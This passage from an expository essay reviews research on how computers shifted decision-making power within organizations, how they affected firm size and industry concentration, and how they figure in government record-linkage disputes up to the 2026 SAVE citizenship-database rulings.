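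Reinforcement politics explains only part of this change. An agency's leaders may welcome a system that makes decisions faster and more uniform and leaves their staff less room to depart from the rules. But the theory does not predict that designers will gain discretion, and the Irvine group had found that computer specialists gained little. Kraemer and King attributed this in 1986 to specialists not using the information their machines produced. That explanation no longer applies when the program itself decides who receives a grant.

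The leaders still have formal authority over the designers and could in principle review every choice, but they may not know a choice exists until someone complains. However, this evidence comes from agencies that make very large numbers of standard decisions. A social worker deciding whether a child is safe at home relies on a lot of information that no form records, so that decision would be harder to move into a program.

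### Is power something that can move?

All these studies are about who gained power and who lost it. In *Information Technology, Control and Power* (1992), Bloomfield and Coombs object that this approach treats power as a stock that managers can keep at the top or pass down. They argue that power exists in relationships between people and depends on what those people know and how they understand their work. An information system can therefore change how power works even when decisions are still made at the same level of the organization.

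Suppose a hospital starts sending its surgeons monthly figures on what each of their operations costs. The surgeons still decide on treatment, and no manager overrules them. But after a year they have begun to feel that they must justify expensive operations. A researcher who asked who makes the decisions would find no change, although the hospital's managers now influence many of them.

The Irvine results give the objection some support. Kraemer and Dutton defined a power shift as a gain in one person's decision-making effectiveness at another's expense. Yet they found that somebody had gained influence in 54% of the cities, while somebody had lost it in only 27%. Together these figures roughly equal the 80% of cities that had any change, so few cities can have had both a winner and a loser. In New City, the city manager and the department heads could both gain from the same budget system,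 because each could see something previously hidden.

But the objection is weaker against measures of decision rights, which can pass from one person to another. If a department head could once hire a clerk and now needs the city manager's approval, the manager has gained a right that the department head has lost, whatever either of them thinks. Researchers can count such changes, as Bloom and his colleagues later did for plant managers. The objection is stronger against a general score for "influence", which combines these rights with knowledge, habit and reputation. In the hospital example, a researcher would have to compare the operations the surgeons chose before and after the figures began to arrive.

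## What did later studies find about different technologies in firms?

Starting in the late 1990s, economists studied larger samples of firms than earlier researchers had, and recorded which technologies each firm used. They could then test the prediction of Garicano's model that some technologies move decisions up the hierarchy while others move them down.

### Planning software, design tools and intranets

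Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested the model directly in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They illustrated it with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors in distant countries once had the power to decide on war and peace, because instructions from home took too long to arrive. Faster communication let ministers take those decisions back. Nurses, however, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they have better access to information.

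The economists combined interviews with plant managers in 2006 with a data company's records of the hardware and software that firms had used since 2000. The sample contained about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and the median plant had 153 workers. They studied three technologies:

- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's data on orders, stock, production and finance into one system. If a fire closes a supplier of filters, the manager of an exhaust factory can see how many filters are left, which orders are most urgent and who else sells filters.
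- Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps production workers solve technical problems themselves.
- Intranets, which the economists measured by the private data lines between a firm's sites, make it cheaper to ask headquarters.

ERP is the hardest of these technologies to classify because headquarters can use it too. It could in principle have moved decisions up by giving headquarters information that only the plants used to have. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish manufacturers, computing managers rated ERP 3.8 out of 5 for giving top managers more and better information, but only 2.8 for passing on their instructions faster. They thought it informed middle managers about as well.

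Bloom and colleagues measured plant managers' autonomy with the four questions described earlier, about investment, hiring, new products and sales. To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work on the shop floor and who allocated tasks. They counted workers as autonomous only if workers mostly decided both, which was the case in about 8% of firms.

The table compares firms that had a technology at all their sites with similar firms without it. A dash marks a comparison that the main analysis did not include.

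| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers are autonomous | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher by 0.19 standard deviations | — | — |
| CAD/CAM | — | Higher by 10 percentage points | About 28% wider |
| Intranet | Lower by 0.19 standard deviations | Lower by 4 points, but not statistically significant | No clear difference |

All the clear results match Garicano's model. However, the CAD/CAM results depend on very few firms, since only about 3% of the sample used the technology.

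The effects on plant managers are modest. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.19 standard deviations would move a firm from the middle of a ranking of 100 firms to about 58th from the bottom. Bloom and colleagues also calculated that if ERP spread to another 20% of firms, average autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations, about as much as if the share of graduates in the workforce grew by 38%. They called this substantial, but it would move a typical firm up by less than two places in that ranking.

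The effects of ERP and intranets on plant managers' autonomy almost exactly cancel, so a firm that installed both would show practically no change. The number of computers per employee also had no clear relationship with autonomy. These findings may help explain why researchers in earlier decades, who treated all computers as one technology, got conflicting results.

### Did the technologies cause the difference?

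Firms that already delegate a lot may be more likely to buy ERP, because their plant managers need the information. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that affected whether a firm used ERP but had no other connection with how much it delegated.

For ERP, they used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where five engineers founded SAP, the leading ERP supplier, in 1972. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, those closer to Walldorf were more likely to use ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. Distance predicted whether a firm used SAP's software but not whether it used a rival's. Distance also had no clear relationship with firm size, workers' skills or the use of intranets. These checks make it less likely that firms near Walldorf delegated more for some reason other than ERP.

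For intranets, they used the price of private data lines, which varied between countries partly because of regulation. In industries that relied heavily on intranets, plant managers had more autonomy in countries where the lines were expensive, as the model predicts.

Both methods gave effects in the expected direction, but 10 to 15 times as large as in the simple comparison. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring ERP could have made the simple estimate of its effect too small. Another possibility is that the instruments were too weakly related to the technologies, which can make such estimates unreliable. Economists often look for an F statistic, which measures the strength of that relationship, of at least 10. The published figures imply about 5 for distance and 3 for line prices. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that both instruments were weaker than they would have liked,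 so these results add some support for the direction of the effects but provide little evidence of their size.

The opposite effects of ERP and intranets are probably better evidence. Firms with one of these technologies were more likely to have the other, so general enthusiasm for computers cannot explain why ERP was associated with more autonomy and intranets with less. But a hidden cause could still explain the difference. For example, a firm that trusts its plant managers might buy them good software and see less need for a fast connection to headquarters.

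The opposite effects of ERP and intranets also count against some other explanations. Both technologies should have increased local autonomy if they mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, or reduced it if they mainly gave headquarters local knowledge. Monitoring is harder to rule out, because headquarters might use ERP to measure a plant's results and an intranet to see what its manager is doing. The findings barely changed when the economists adjusted for plant managers' bonuses, but they called this a crude test.

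### Two kinds of computer in trucks

American trucking is a better test of monitoring, because companies installed two kinds of on-board computer with different functions. Trip recorders, which cost about $500 in 1992, stored a truck's speed, braking and stops for the company to read after the trip. Electronic vehicle management systems, which cost $3,000 to $4,000, recorded the same information but could also send it immediately, report the truck's location and carry messages between the driver and the dispatcher, who assigns loads.

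*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) examined how on-board computers affected whether drivers owned their trucks. Ownership matters for control because an owner-driver can refuse a load, which is a particular problem when a dispatcher has found a load for the return journey and has no other truck nearby. But owner-drivers take better care of their trucks. An employee can drive too fast, take a long break and still arrive on time, while the company pays for the wear. A computer that records how employees drive removes much of the reason to use owner-drivers.

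The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. Over the same period, the share with on-board computers rose from almost nothing to about a fifth. To see whether the changes were connected, Baker and Hubbard used surveys of more than 54,000 trucks. They grouped the trucks by home state, cargo, trailer and distance. One group, for example, might be trucks based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers. Driver ownership fell more in groups that installed more computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers have more opportunity to speed and then rest. Baker and Hubbard estimated that the computers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership.

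Fuel use provides some evidence that monitoring changed how people drove. On long hauls, trip recorders were associated with fuel economy that was 0.29 miles per gallon higher for employees but only 0.13 higher for owner-drivers, who already had a reason to drive carefully. The difference between the two groups was only weakly statistically significant, because few owner-drivers had recorders.

The main estimates used only 426 of the 3,676 groups, those with both owner-drivers and employees in both years. A simpler calculation using all the groups showed no clear effect. Baker and Hubbard point out that nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so their share of owner-drivers could not fall. The effect reappeared when they applied a method designed to reduce this problem to all the groups. A preliminary analysis of 1992 to 1997 found a similar relationship, though the computers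 had a smaller effect overall because few companies were adding trip recorders by then.

In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard studied whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. The two kinds of computer had different effects on that choice.

Trip recorders made it more attractive for companies to use their own fleets. Drivers in these fleets often unload and sort goods as well as drive, which makes them harder to manage. For example, a driver can spend too long unloading and then speed to the next stop. The recorder shows how long each stop took, which makes it easier to give drivers both kinds of work.

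The more advanced systems favoured hired carriers. A dispatcher who knows where every truck is can find new loads more easily and redirect drivers during a trip. Baker and Hubbard argued that this matters more to carriers that own their trucks, because they gain more from keeping those trucks full.

The timing fits both arguments. The share of trucks in companies' own fleets rose from 50.1% in 1987 to 54.6% in 1992, when trip recorders were spreading. It then fell to 51.7% in 1997, when nearly all the growth was in the advanced systems. Where the use of trip recorders in a group of similar trucks grew by 20 points more, the share in companies' own fleets rose by 2 points more. If those trucks had the advanced systems instead, the share of hired carriers would be about 3 points higher.

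The effect of trip recorders was clearest for packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers often unload and sort, and did not appear for raw materials and bulky goods, which they seldom handle. This makes it more likely that monitoring caused the change, since there is no obvious reason why a general trend towards companies' own fleets would follow that pattern. However, Baker and Hubbard could not separate the effects of monitoring and coordination when they used instrumental variables, because none of these variables affected one kind of computer without the other.

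Together, the trucking studies support the idea that a boss who can watch people's actions has less need to delegate. When an employee replaces an owner-driver, the right to turn down a load passes from the driver to the company.

The study of advanced systems measured which firm did the work, while the study of intranets measured who made decisions within a firm. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though better communication moved work out of large companies in the first and gave headquarters more control in the second. Suppose a furniture maker sells its trucks and hires a carrier that tracks its drivers by satellite. The furniture maker loses control of its deliveries, while the carrier's dispatcher can give drivers new instructions on the road. The same device has moved control from one firm to another and centralized it within the second firm.

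### Computers and decentralized work

Other economists found that computers and local decision-making tend to go together. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's main claim in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002) is that computers, reorganized work and new products are complements, meaning each is worth more to a firm that has the others. In the 1999 version, they described the reorganized workplace as having broader jobs, more decentralized decisions and more self-managed teams. Managers they surveyed also believed that computers had increased workers' autonomy and the skills they needed.

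An invented example shows why a firm may have to adopt complements together. The table gives the firm's yearly profit per worker, in hundreds of dollars, before subtracting the cost of new computers.

| | Managers decide | Workers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Old computers | 100 | 97 |
| New computers | 102 | 110 |

If new computers cost 12 per worker, the firm should change nothing, because buying them and delegating would leave it with 98. If the price falls to 5, making both changes would leave it with 105, but making either one alone would leave it with 97. A manager who tried only one of the changes would conclude that it did not work.

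In this example, cheaper computers lead to decentralization only because the firm's workers can use them to make better decisions. If the workers lacked that skill, the firm might gain more by keeping decisions with managers. Bresnahan and colleagues found that computers and the new kind of workplace both complemented workers' skills, which suggests that the effect of computers depends on how skilled their users are.

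The finding by Bresnahan's team is harder to reconcile with the study of ERP and intranets. Bloom and colleagues took their questions about the pace of work and the allocation of tasks from Bresnahan's team, but found no clear relationship between workers' autonomy and the number of computers per employee. One possible reason is that Bresnahan's team also counted other features of the workplace, such as self-managing teams. Another is that people in the two samples used computers for different things. A count of computers does not show whether people use them to find answers or to ask for instructions.

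Later work gives mixed support to the idea of complements. *The Extroverted Firm*, by Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson, examined how well 253 firms could detect and respond to outside changes, such as shifts in what customers wanted. Computers brought higher returns in firms that did this well, especially if those firms also decentralized decisions. This fits Burlingame's argument that computers can give local people the information they need to act.

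But *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* stresses how hard it is to find representative evidence that computers and reorganization together explain the rapid productivity growth of the early 2000s. It may have measured only short-term effects, so firms could have benefited later. Even so, this difficulty is a reason to be cautious about applying results from a few hundred firms to a whole economy.

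### Firms that have nobody to copy

A firm's need to delegate may also depend on how many other firms have already tried a technology. In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues modelled a firm whose headquarters has only public information about a new technology. A local manager knows more, but may use that knowledge for personal ends. As more firms try the technology, more information becomes public, and headquarters has less reason to rely on the manager.

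Suppose a manager always knows whether a new machine would suit the plant, but acts in the firm's interest only 75% of the time. When few other firms have tried the machine, headquarters would make the right choice 60% of the time, so it should let the manager decide. After hundreds of firms have reported their results, headquarters would be right 90% of the time and should make the decision itself.

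The model predicts more delegation in firms near the technological frontier, which have few others to learn from. It also predicts more delegation in industries where firms differ widely, because other firms' experience is less relevant, and in young firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found all three patterns in data on French and British firms from the 1990s. These are correlations, so they do not show that a lack of public information caused firms to delegate. Young firms, for instance, may have founders who prefer to delegate.

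Carter suggested that early computers centralized firms and that later ones did not, perhaps because firms had become more familiar with them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, familiarity instead centralizes firms, because headquarters can take decisions back once it has learned from other firms what works. Each account could be true of a different kind of knowledge. Headquarters may learn from other firms which machine to buy, while workers learn from experience how to run it without asking for help.

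### Why removing a layer may centralize decisions

In a study of more than 300 large American companies published in 2006, Rajan and Wulf found that the typical chief executive had about four direct reports in 1986 and about seven in 1998. They took this as a sign of delegation.

Whether decisions moved down depends on who took over the work of the managers in between. Imagine a company in which ten division heads report to two group heads, who report to the chief executive. Division heads can approve investments of up to $1 million, and group heads can approve up to $10 million. Each year there are 60 proposals between those limits and five larger ones, which go to the chief executive. The company then abolishes the group heads' posts. It could do any of the following:

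- It raises the division heads' limit to $10 million. They gain 60 decisions, and the chief executive still makes five.
- It leaves the limit at $1 million. The chief executive now has 65 decisions to make.
- It leaves the limit at $1 million but appoints a finance director at headquarters to decide the 60 proposals.

In all three cases the company has one fewer layer of management, and all ten division heads report directly to the chief executive. Only the first change gives them more authority on paper. The second may give them more in practice, because a chief executive with 65 proposals to read may approve many without checking them. The third avoids this by adding a specialist who has time to check.

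Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2014), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, found that many companies had made appointments of this third kind. The group of managers who reported directly to the chief executive roughly doubled in size from the mid-1980s. Most of the growth came from managers responsible for one function across the whole company, such as finance, law or marketing, rather than from heads of divisions. They called this "functional centralization". The finding weakens the view that having more direct reports shows delegation, although a finance director can set common rules and still leave individual decisions to the divisions.

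They linked the change to investment in information technology and to how many different businesses a company ran, and the links differed between functions. Computers probably don't fully explain why firms became flatter, since the earlier study by Guadalupe and Wulf found that stronger competition also led companies to remove senior posts.

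## Did computing make firms larger and industries more concentrated?

Computers can change who makes decisions inside firms, how much work firms do themselves, and what share of an industry's sales each firm gets. An influential 1980s forecast was that computers would shift work from large firms to markets.

### The forecast: firms will buy more and make less

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted that cheaper coordination would lead firms to buy more from outside suppliers. They published the full argument in 1987, ten years before Malone forecast that decisions would move up the hierarchy and then back down.

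They compared two ways of obtaining a component or service. In a market, the buyer chooses among many sellers. In a hierarchy, managers arrange the supply and the buyer has only one supplier, usually another part of the same firm. Markets tend to have lower production costs, because one factory can serve many buyers. But they have higher coordination costs, because buyers must compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Coordination costs are highest when a supplier has to tailor the product to one buyer, or when the product is hard to describe.

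The table gives invented costs in dollars per component, with production first and coordination second.

| | Make it | Buy it (standard part) | Buy it (custom part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before computers | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 + 30 = 120 | 90 + 60 = 150 |
| Coordination costs fall by 60% | 100 + 4 = 104 | 90 + 12 = 102 | 90 + 24 = 114 |

When coordination becomes 60% cheaper everywhere, the cost of buying falls more than the cost of making, because buying needs more coordination. The firm should now buy the standard part and keep making the custom one. Malone and his co-authors also expected technology to make more products suitable for markets. Flexible machinery would make goods cheaper to customize, and electronic links would make complicated descriptions cheaper to send. They expected firms to use computers to work more closely with a single supplier where products remained both customized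 and complex.

Malone and colleagues' main example was air travel. After airlines introduced computerized reservation systems, the share of bookings made through travel agents rose from 35% to 70%. United Airlines owned the first system, which could book only United flights. American Airlines then offered one that covered every airline but listed American's flights first. Other airlines and the regulator eventually forced both companies to remove these biases. Malone and colleagues expected competition and the law to remove similar biases in other industries.

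Customers could compare more sellers, but United and American still owned the two systems and charged other airlines for using them. Moreover, the forecast was about how much firms would make in-house, which is different from market concentration. A carmaker that stops making its own seats will employ fewer people, but it can still sell as many cars.

### Early evidence of smaller firms

Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues tested the forecast in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994). The average US firm had been losing employees, and they wanted to know whether computers were partly responsible. They compared each industry's investment in information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Higher investment was followed by smaller firms, and the relationship was strongest after two to three years.

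The delay is some evidence that the computers came first, but an industry's average firm size can fall even as its largest firms grow. For example, an industry might start with ten firms of 100 workers each. If one grows to 200 workers and ten new firms open with 10 workers each, the average falls from 100 workers to 60, while the largest firm's share of the industry's jobs rises from 10% to nearly 17%. So the 1994 result could be right even if computers were also helping the biggest firms grow.

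### Copying a shop's routines

Later research mostly linked computing to larger firms. The main explanation is that software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy. For example, once a cookie chain has a program that works out how much dough to mix, it can use the program in its next shop too.

Mrs. Fields Cookies used computers to centralize store decisions in the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how its system forecast customer traffic and gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The managers' role was to carry out these instructions. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

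Walmart applied the idea on a much larger scale. Starting in 1987, it connected every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the country's largest private satellite network. Headquarters could then see each store's sales in real time. By 1991 Walmart also had Retail Link, which generated each store's replenishment orders and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much of it. But Wyner and Malone reported that Walmart left some pricing to its store managers.

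An invented example shows why such systems can favour large chains. Suppose a system costs $10 million a year to develop and run, and saves each shop $20,000 a year. A chain with 100 shops would lose $8 million a year by building it. A chain with 1,000 shops would gain $10 million, which it could spend on lower prices or new shops, and each new shop would save another $20,000. But if a software company rented the same system to anyone for $5,000 a year per shop, both chains would gain $15,000 per shop, and the larger one would get no advantage from its size. So software should favour large firms mainly when their rivals cannot buy something equally good.

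As chains spread, the share of US retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Private equity firms also bought up small businesses, from opticians to car washes, and combined them. Purchases that added a company to one they already owned rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to software, because an investor who combines 50 car washes may also get cheaper loans or better prices from suppliers.

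### Firms' own software and industry concentration

In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2020) found a strong link between rising concentration across US industries and proprietary systems, which rivals cannot simply buy. He estimated that these systems accounted for most of the increase and that the four largest firms in each industry benefited disproportionately.

The spending was large enough to matter. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (2021), Bessen reported that firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use, nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than information technology. He also argued that this spending did not come mainly from big technology companies, whose industries employ a relatively small share of software developers.

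The link alone would not show that software caused concentration, because dominant firms have more money to spend on software. Bessen therefore used an instrument, as Bloom and colleagues did in their study of ERP and intranets. His was the share of an industry's workers who sit down to do their jobs. People at desks are more likely to use computers, so industries with many desk workers should adopt new systems earlier and more intensively. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues adopted the same instrument. According to their 2025 slides, it combines ratings of nearly 14,000 jobs with census data from 2000 and covers 264 industries.

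The instrument is valid only if desk work affects concentration through computing alone, which is doubtful. Banks and insurers have many desk workers, and changes in regulation could have helped the largest of them grow. A bank can also serve customers in another state more easily than a restaurant can, even without better software. If such differences matter, Bessen's method would attribute some of their effects to computers.

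### Sales grow faster than headcount

*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) used data on individual firms, while the 1994 study, which Brynjolfsson also worked on, had only industry averages. The data came from US Census Bureau records for 2004 to 2013, and a later version of the paper describes the sample as about 5,000 firms. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang measured each firm's spending on information technology per worker and adjusted for its other investment. They also adjusted for lasting differences between firms, so that a firm that had always been large would not distort the results.

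In a summary for ProMarket, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang give these average effects:

- An extra $60 of spending per worker went with two more employees and $1 million more revenue.
- A 1% increase in spending per worker went with 0.03% more establishments, such as shops or offices, and a 0.1% fall in the share of revenue paid to workers.

When they divided each industry's firms into five groups by sales, revenue rose most among the largest firms, and the increase was statistically significant only for larger firms. In the later version, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues describe the effects on employment as "smaller and more ambiguous" than those on sales. They call this pattern "scale without mass" because firms sell much more without hiring many more people.

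Outsourcing could produce part of the same pattern, because a firm that starts buying work it used to do itself will also have more sales per worker, as the 1986 forecast would predict. But it would not explain why firms that spent more on computing had more establishments and operated in more places. Copying routines to new sites explains this better. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, used information technology to introduce one new procedure in 4,000 pharmacies.

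The effect on revenue looks too large to come from computers alone. In a firm of 1,000 workers, $60 per worker is $60,000, about 6% of the extra $1 million in sales. Firms that bought more computers probably also trained staff, redesigned jobs or opened shops they had already planned. The economists found similar results when they compared changes over periods of up to five years and when they used the share of desk workers as an instrument, and concluded that the effect was causal. But Bessen used the same instrument, so the two studies could share an error.

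### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) shows that sales became more concentrated in the great majority of the US industries it covers. It uses Economic Census records from 1982 to 2012 on firms in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transport. Other official data show that very large firms, those with over 5,000 workers, provided 28% of US jobs in 1987 and 34% by 2016. Computers are one of several possible causes of the increase in sales concentration.

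They argue that sales moved to the most productive firms in each industry, which they call superstars. In their model, the share of a firm's value added (roughly, its sales minus the cost of its materials) that goes to workers is

α/m

where α measures the importance of labour in production and m is the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.7, a firm with a markup of 1 pays 70% of its value added to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.4 pays 50%. If each produces half of an industry's value added, workers receive 60% overall. If the superstar's share grows to three quarters, workers receive 55%, although neither firm has changed how it divides its own income.

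The data fit this account. Labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, mainly because business moved to firms where labour's share was lower. Productivity and innovation also grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, which makes weak competition less likely as a general explanation. So does the similar trend in Europe, where competition authorities were tougher on large firms.

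Autor and colleagues suggest that software could have helped superstar firms if it has a large fixed cost, and mention Walmart's investments in managing its stock and deliveries. They also suggest that globalization or price-comparison websites could have made customers more sensitive to price and quality. That would complicate the forecast by Malone, Yates and Benjamin, who expected computers to help buyers compare more suppliers. If every buyer can easily find the best supplier, that supplier may take most of the sales.

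Bessen has argued against several rival explanations of why large firms have stayed dominant. In ProMarket's *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (2022), he points out that dominant firms have acquired other companies at a lower rate since the late 1990s, so weaker merger control cannot easily explain a change that began around 2000. But globalization and easier price comparison could still have contributed.

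### More concentrated across the country, less so in each town

A chain can make an industry more concentrated nationally while giving local customers more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have two independent grocers that split local sales equally. Every grocer has 5% of national sales, so the four largest have 20%. A chain then opens one shop in each town, and the three grocers there each get a third of local sales. The chain now has 33% of national sales, and the top-four share has risen to 43%, even though sales within each town are less concentrated than before. Local concentration would rise again if the chain later drove the independents out of business.

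*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) cites research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and others on this possibility. It also lists a study by Rossi-Hansberg and Chang-Tai Hsieh among those that explain rising concentration by technology and economies of scale. The two ideas are compatible, since a firm that can copy its methods cheaply has a reason to enter more towns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly report that retail chains expanding into new areas account for most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990. So computers may have helped chains grow nationally without making them more dominant in local markets.

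### A trend older than computers

Concentration was rising long before firms had computers. Using US tax statistics for 1918 to 2018, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms held about 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

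Computers cannot have caused the early part of this rise, but its timing across industries suggests they may have helped it continue. Before the 1970s, concentration rose more in manufacturing and mining. Afterwards it rose more in services, retail and wholesale, which were also among the sectors where spending on information technology grew fastest, according to the slides by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues. Machinery may have first given large factories an advantage, and software may later have done the same for chains of shops and offices. But whatever was increasing concentration before computers could also have continued without them.

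It is also unclear how much concentration has risen recently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimate that the top-four share across the US private sector has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. ITIF's *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021), a report by a technology policy think tank, calculated from census data that the average industry's top-four share rose by only 1 point between 2002 and 2017. The two estimates cover different periods, and an average across industries can depend heavily on how much weight large industries receive.

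### A large market share is not the same as market power

A firm has market power if it can keep its prices well above its costs without losing too many customers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann point out that concentration can accompany either more or less competition, and that markups are a better measure of market power. In their data, corporate profits as a share of sales had no long-term trend, although concentration rose for a century. ITIF found that between 2002 and 2017, prices rose less in concentrated industries than in the whole economy.

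Autor and colleagues found that larger firms had higher markups, and that the average markup rose when weighted by firm size. Markups are better evidence of market power than sales figures, but software makes them harder to interpret. Suppose new software cuts a firm's cost per extra unit from $8 to $6, and the firm lowers its price from $10 to $9. Its markup, the price divided by that cost, rises from 1.25 to 1.5, although customers pay less. If it sells a million units a year, it earns $1 million more before paying for the software. If the software costs $1 million a year, the firm's profit is unchanged despite the higher markup.

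### How much was due to computing?

There is fairly good evidence that firms which spent more on computing gained sales, and that large firms gained most. Computing therefore probably contributed to national concentration in recent decades, especially in retail and services. Bessen's estimate that it explains most of the increase is plausible but depends heavily on one instrumental variable. Even if he is right, the size of the effect depends on how much concentration rose. If it rose by 5 points, computing added more than 2.5 points, but if it rose by 1 point, computing may have added only slightly more than half a point.

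The evidence that centralized decisions caused this growth is weaker still. Mrs. Fields and Walmart moved decisions to headquarters, but the statistical studies measured spending on technology and did not record who made decisions. That spending can include ERP software, which Bloom and colleagues linked to more autonomy for plant managers. So a firm could grow because its software helped local managers make better decisions.

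## Did computers and networks strengthen states against citizens?

Governments have police, courts and the power to tax, which a firm lacks even when it outgrows its rivals. People have made two opposite forecasts about how computers would affect governments' power. In the 1960s, many Americans feared that central data banks would give officials control over individuals. In the 1980s and 1990s, others predicted that chips and networks would make central control impossible.

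### The National Data Center

The fear of data banks grew out of a plan to help researchers. In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the US government create a national data center. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that the committee had found over 600 major data sets in 20 federal agencies, stored on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers had trouble using this material, or even finding out what existed.

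Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the idea for the government, concluded that the main need was to link records from different agencies, and that collecting the tapes in one place would not be enough. In October 1966 a task force under Carl Kaysen also supported a center, which would report to a new director of statistics in the president's office.

The need to link records also made the plan alarming. To help a researcher learn whether job training raises earnings, for example, the center would have to match each trainee's file with the same person's tax file. Even if it published only averages, it would have to know whose files it was matching, and an official could use the matched files to look up one person. At congressional hearings in 1966, the center's supporters could not explain how it differed from a system for compiling dossiers.

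Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Time reported that he and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire" that would take data from some 20 government bureaus. In August 1968 his subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

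The defeat kept federal records separate but did not reduce their number. A Senate survey that began in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal histories and mental health records. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) argues that private firms that already monitored individuals then expanded to fill the gap.

### What organizations did with their records

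Alan Westin and Michael Baker checked the critics' predictions against how organizations were using computers. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), a National Academy of Sciences project, their team visited 55 organizations with advanced computer systems, including government agencies, police forces and banks. The team compared how each organization had kept records before and after it bought computers.

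Westin and Baker found that most organizations had moved their existing files onto computers without collecting much more information about each person or sharing it more widely. The most sensitive and subjective information usually stayed on paper. Organizations mostly used computers to continue what they were already doing, which resembles the reinforcement politics that researchers later found in city halls.

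The choice of advanced users makes the finding stronger, because these organizations were the most likely to have powerful new dossiers if computers had already created them anywhere. But the team depended on what its hosts were willing to show, and computer storage was still expensive. Westin and Baker wanted new legal protections before the technology improved.

A federal advisory committee had similar concerns, and its *Transmittal Letter to Secretary* lists the study among reports that shared them. In 1973 the committee proposed that nobody should use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. Congress passed the Privacy Act the next year. Three congressional committees had held hearings on computers and privacy between 1966 and 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*.

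The act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, but it has many exceptions. Officials in the same agency can see a record if they need it for their work. An agency can also share records for a "routine use" that it has announced and that is compatible with the reason it collected them. The protection the act gives therefore depends largely on how broadly agencies and judges interpret these exceptions.

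### The order to remove "information silos"

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) on 20 March. It required agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, so those officials could look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind guidance that hindered sharing. It also required "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money.

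These instructions applied only as far as the law allowed, so the dispute moved to the courts. The most important case concerns a separate order from the same month, about checking voters' citizenship. Since 1986, agencies had used a federal system called SAVE to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. Two months after the order, the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states check many voters at once. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reports that by June 2026 at least 25 states had used SAVE and at least 67 million registrations had been scanned.

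On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the expanded system unlawful because Congress had prohibited this kind of centralization. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an appeals court refused to let the system run while the government appealed. The Supreme Court then allowed it to run on 25 September, by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026).

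In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the Privacy Act. The 1996 law forbids anyone to restrict the sharing of information about citizenship or immigration status with the department, regardless of other laws. The ruling applies only while the appeal continues.

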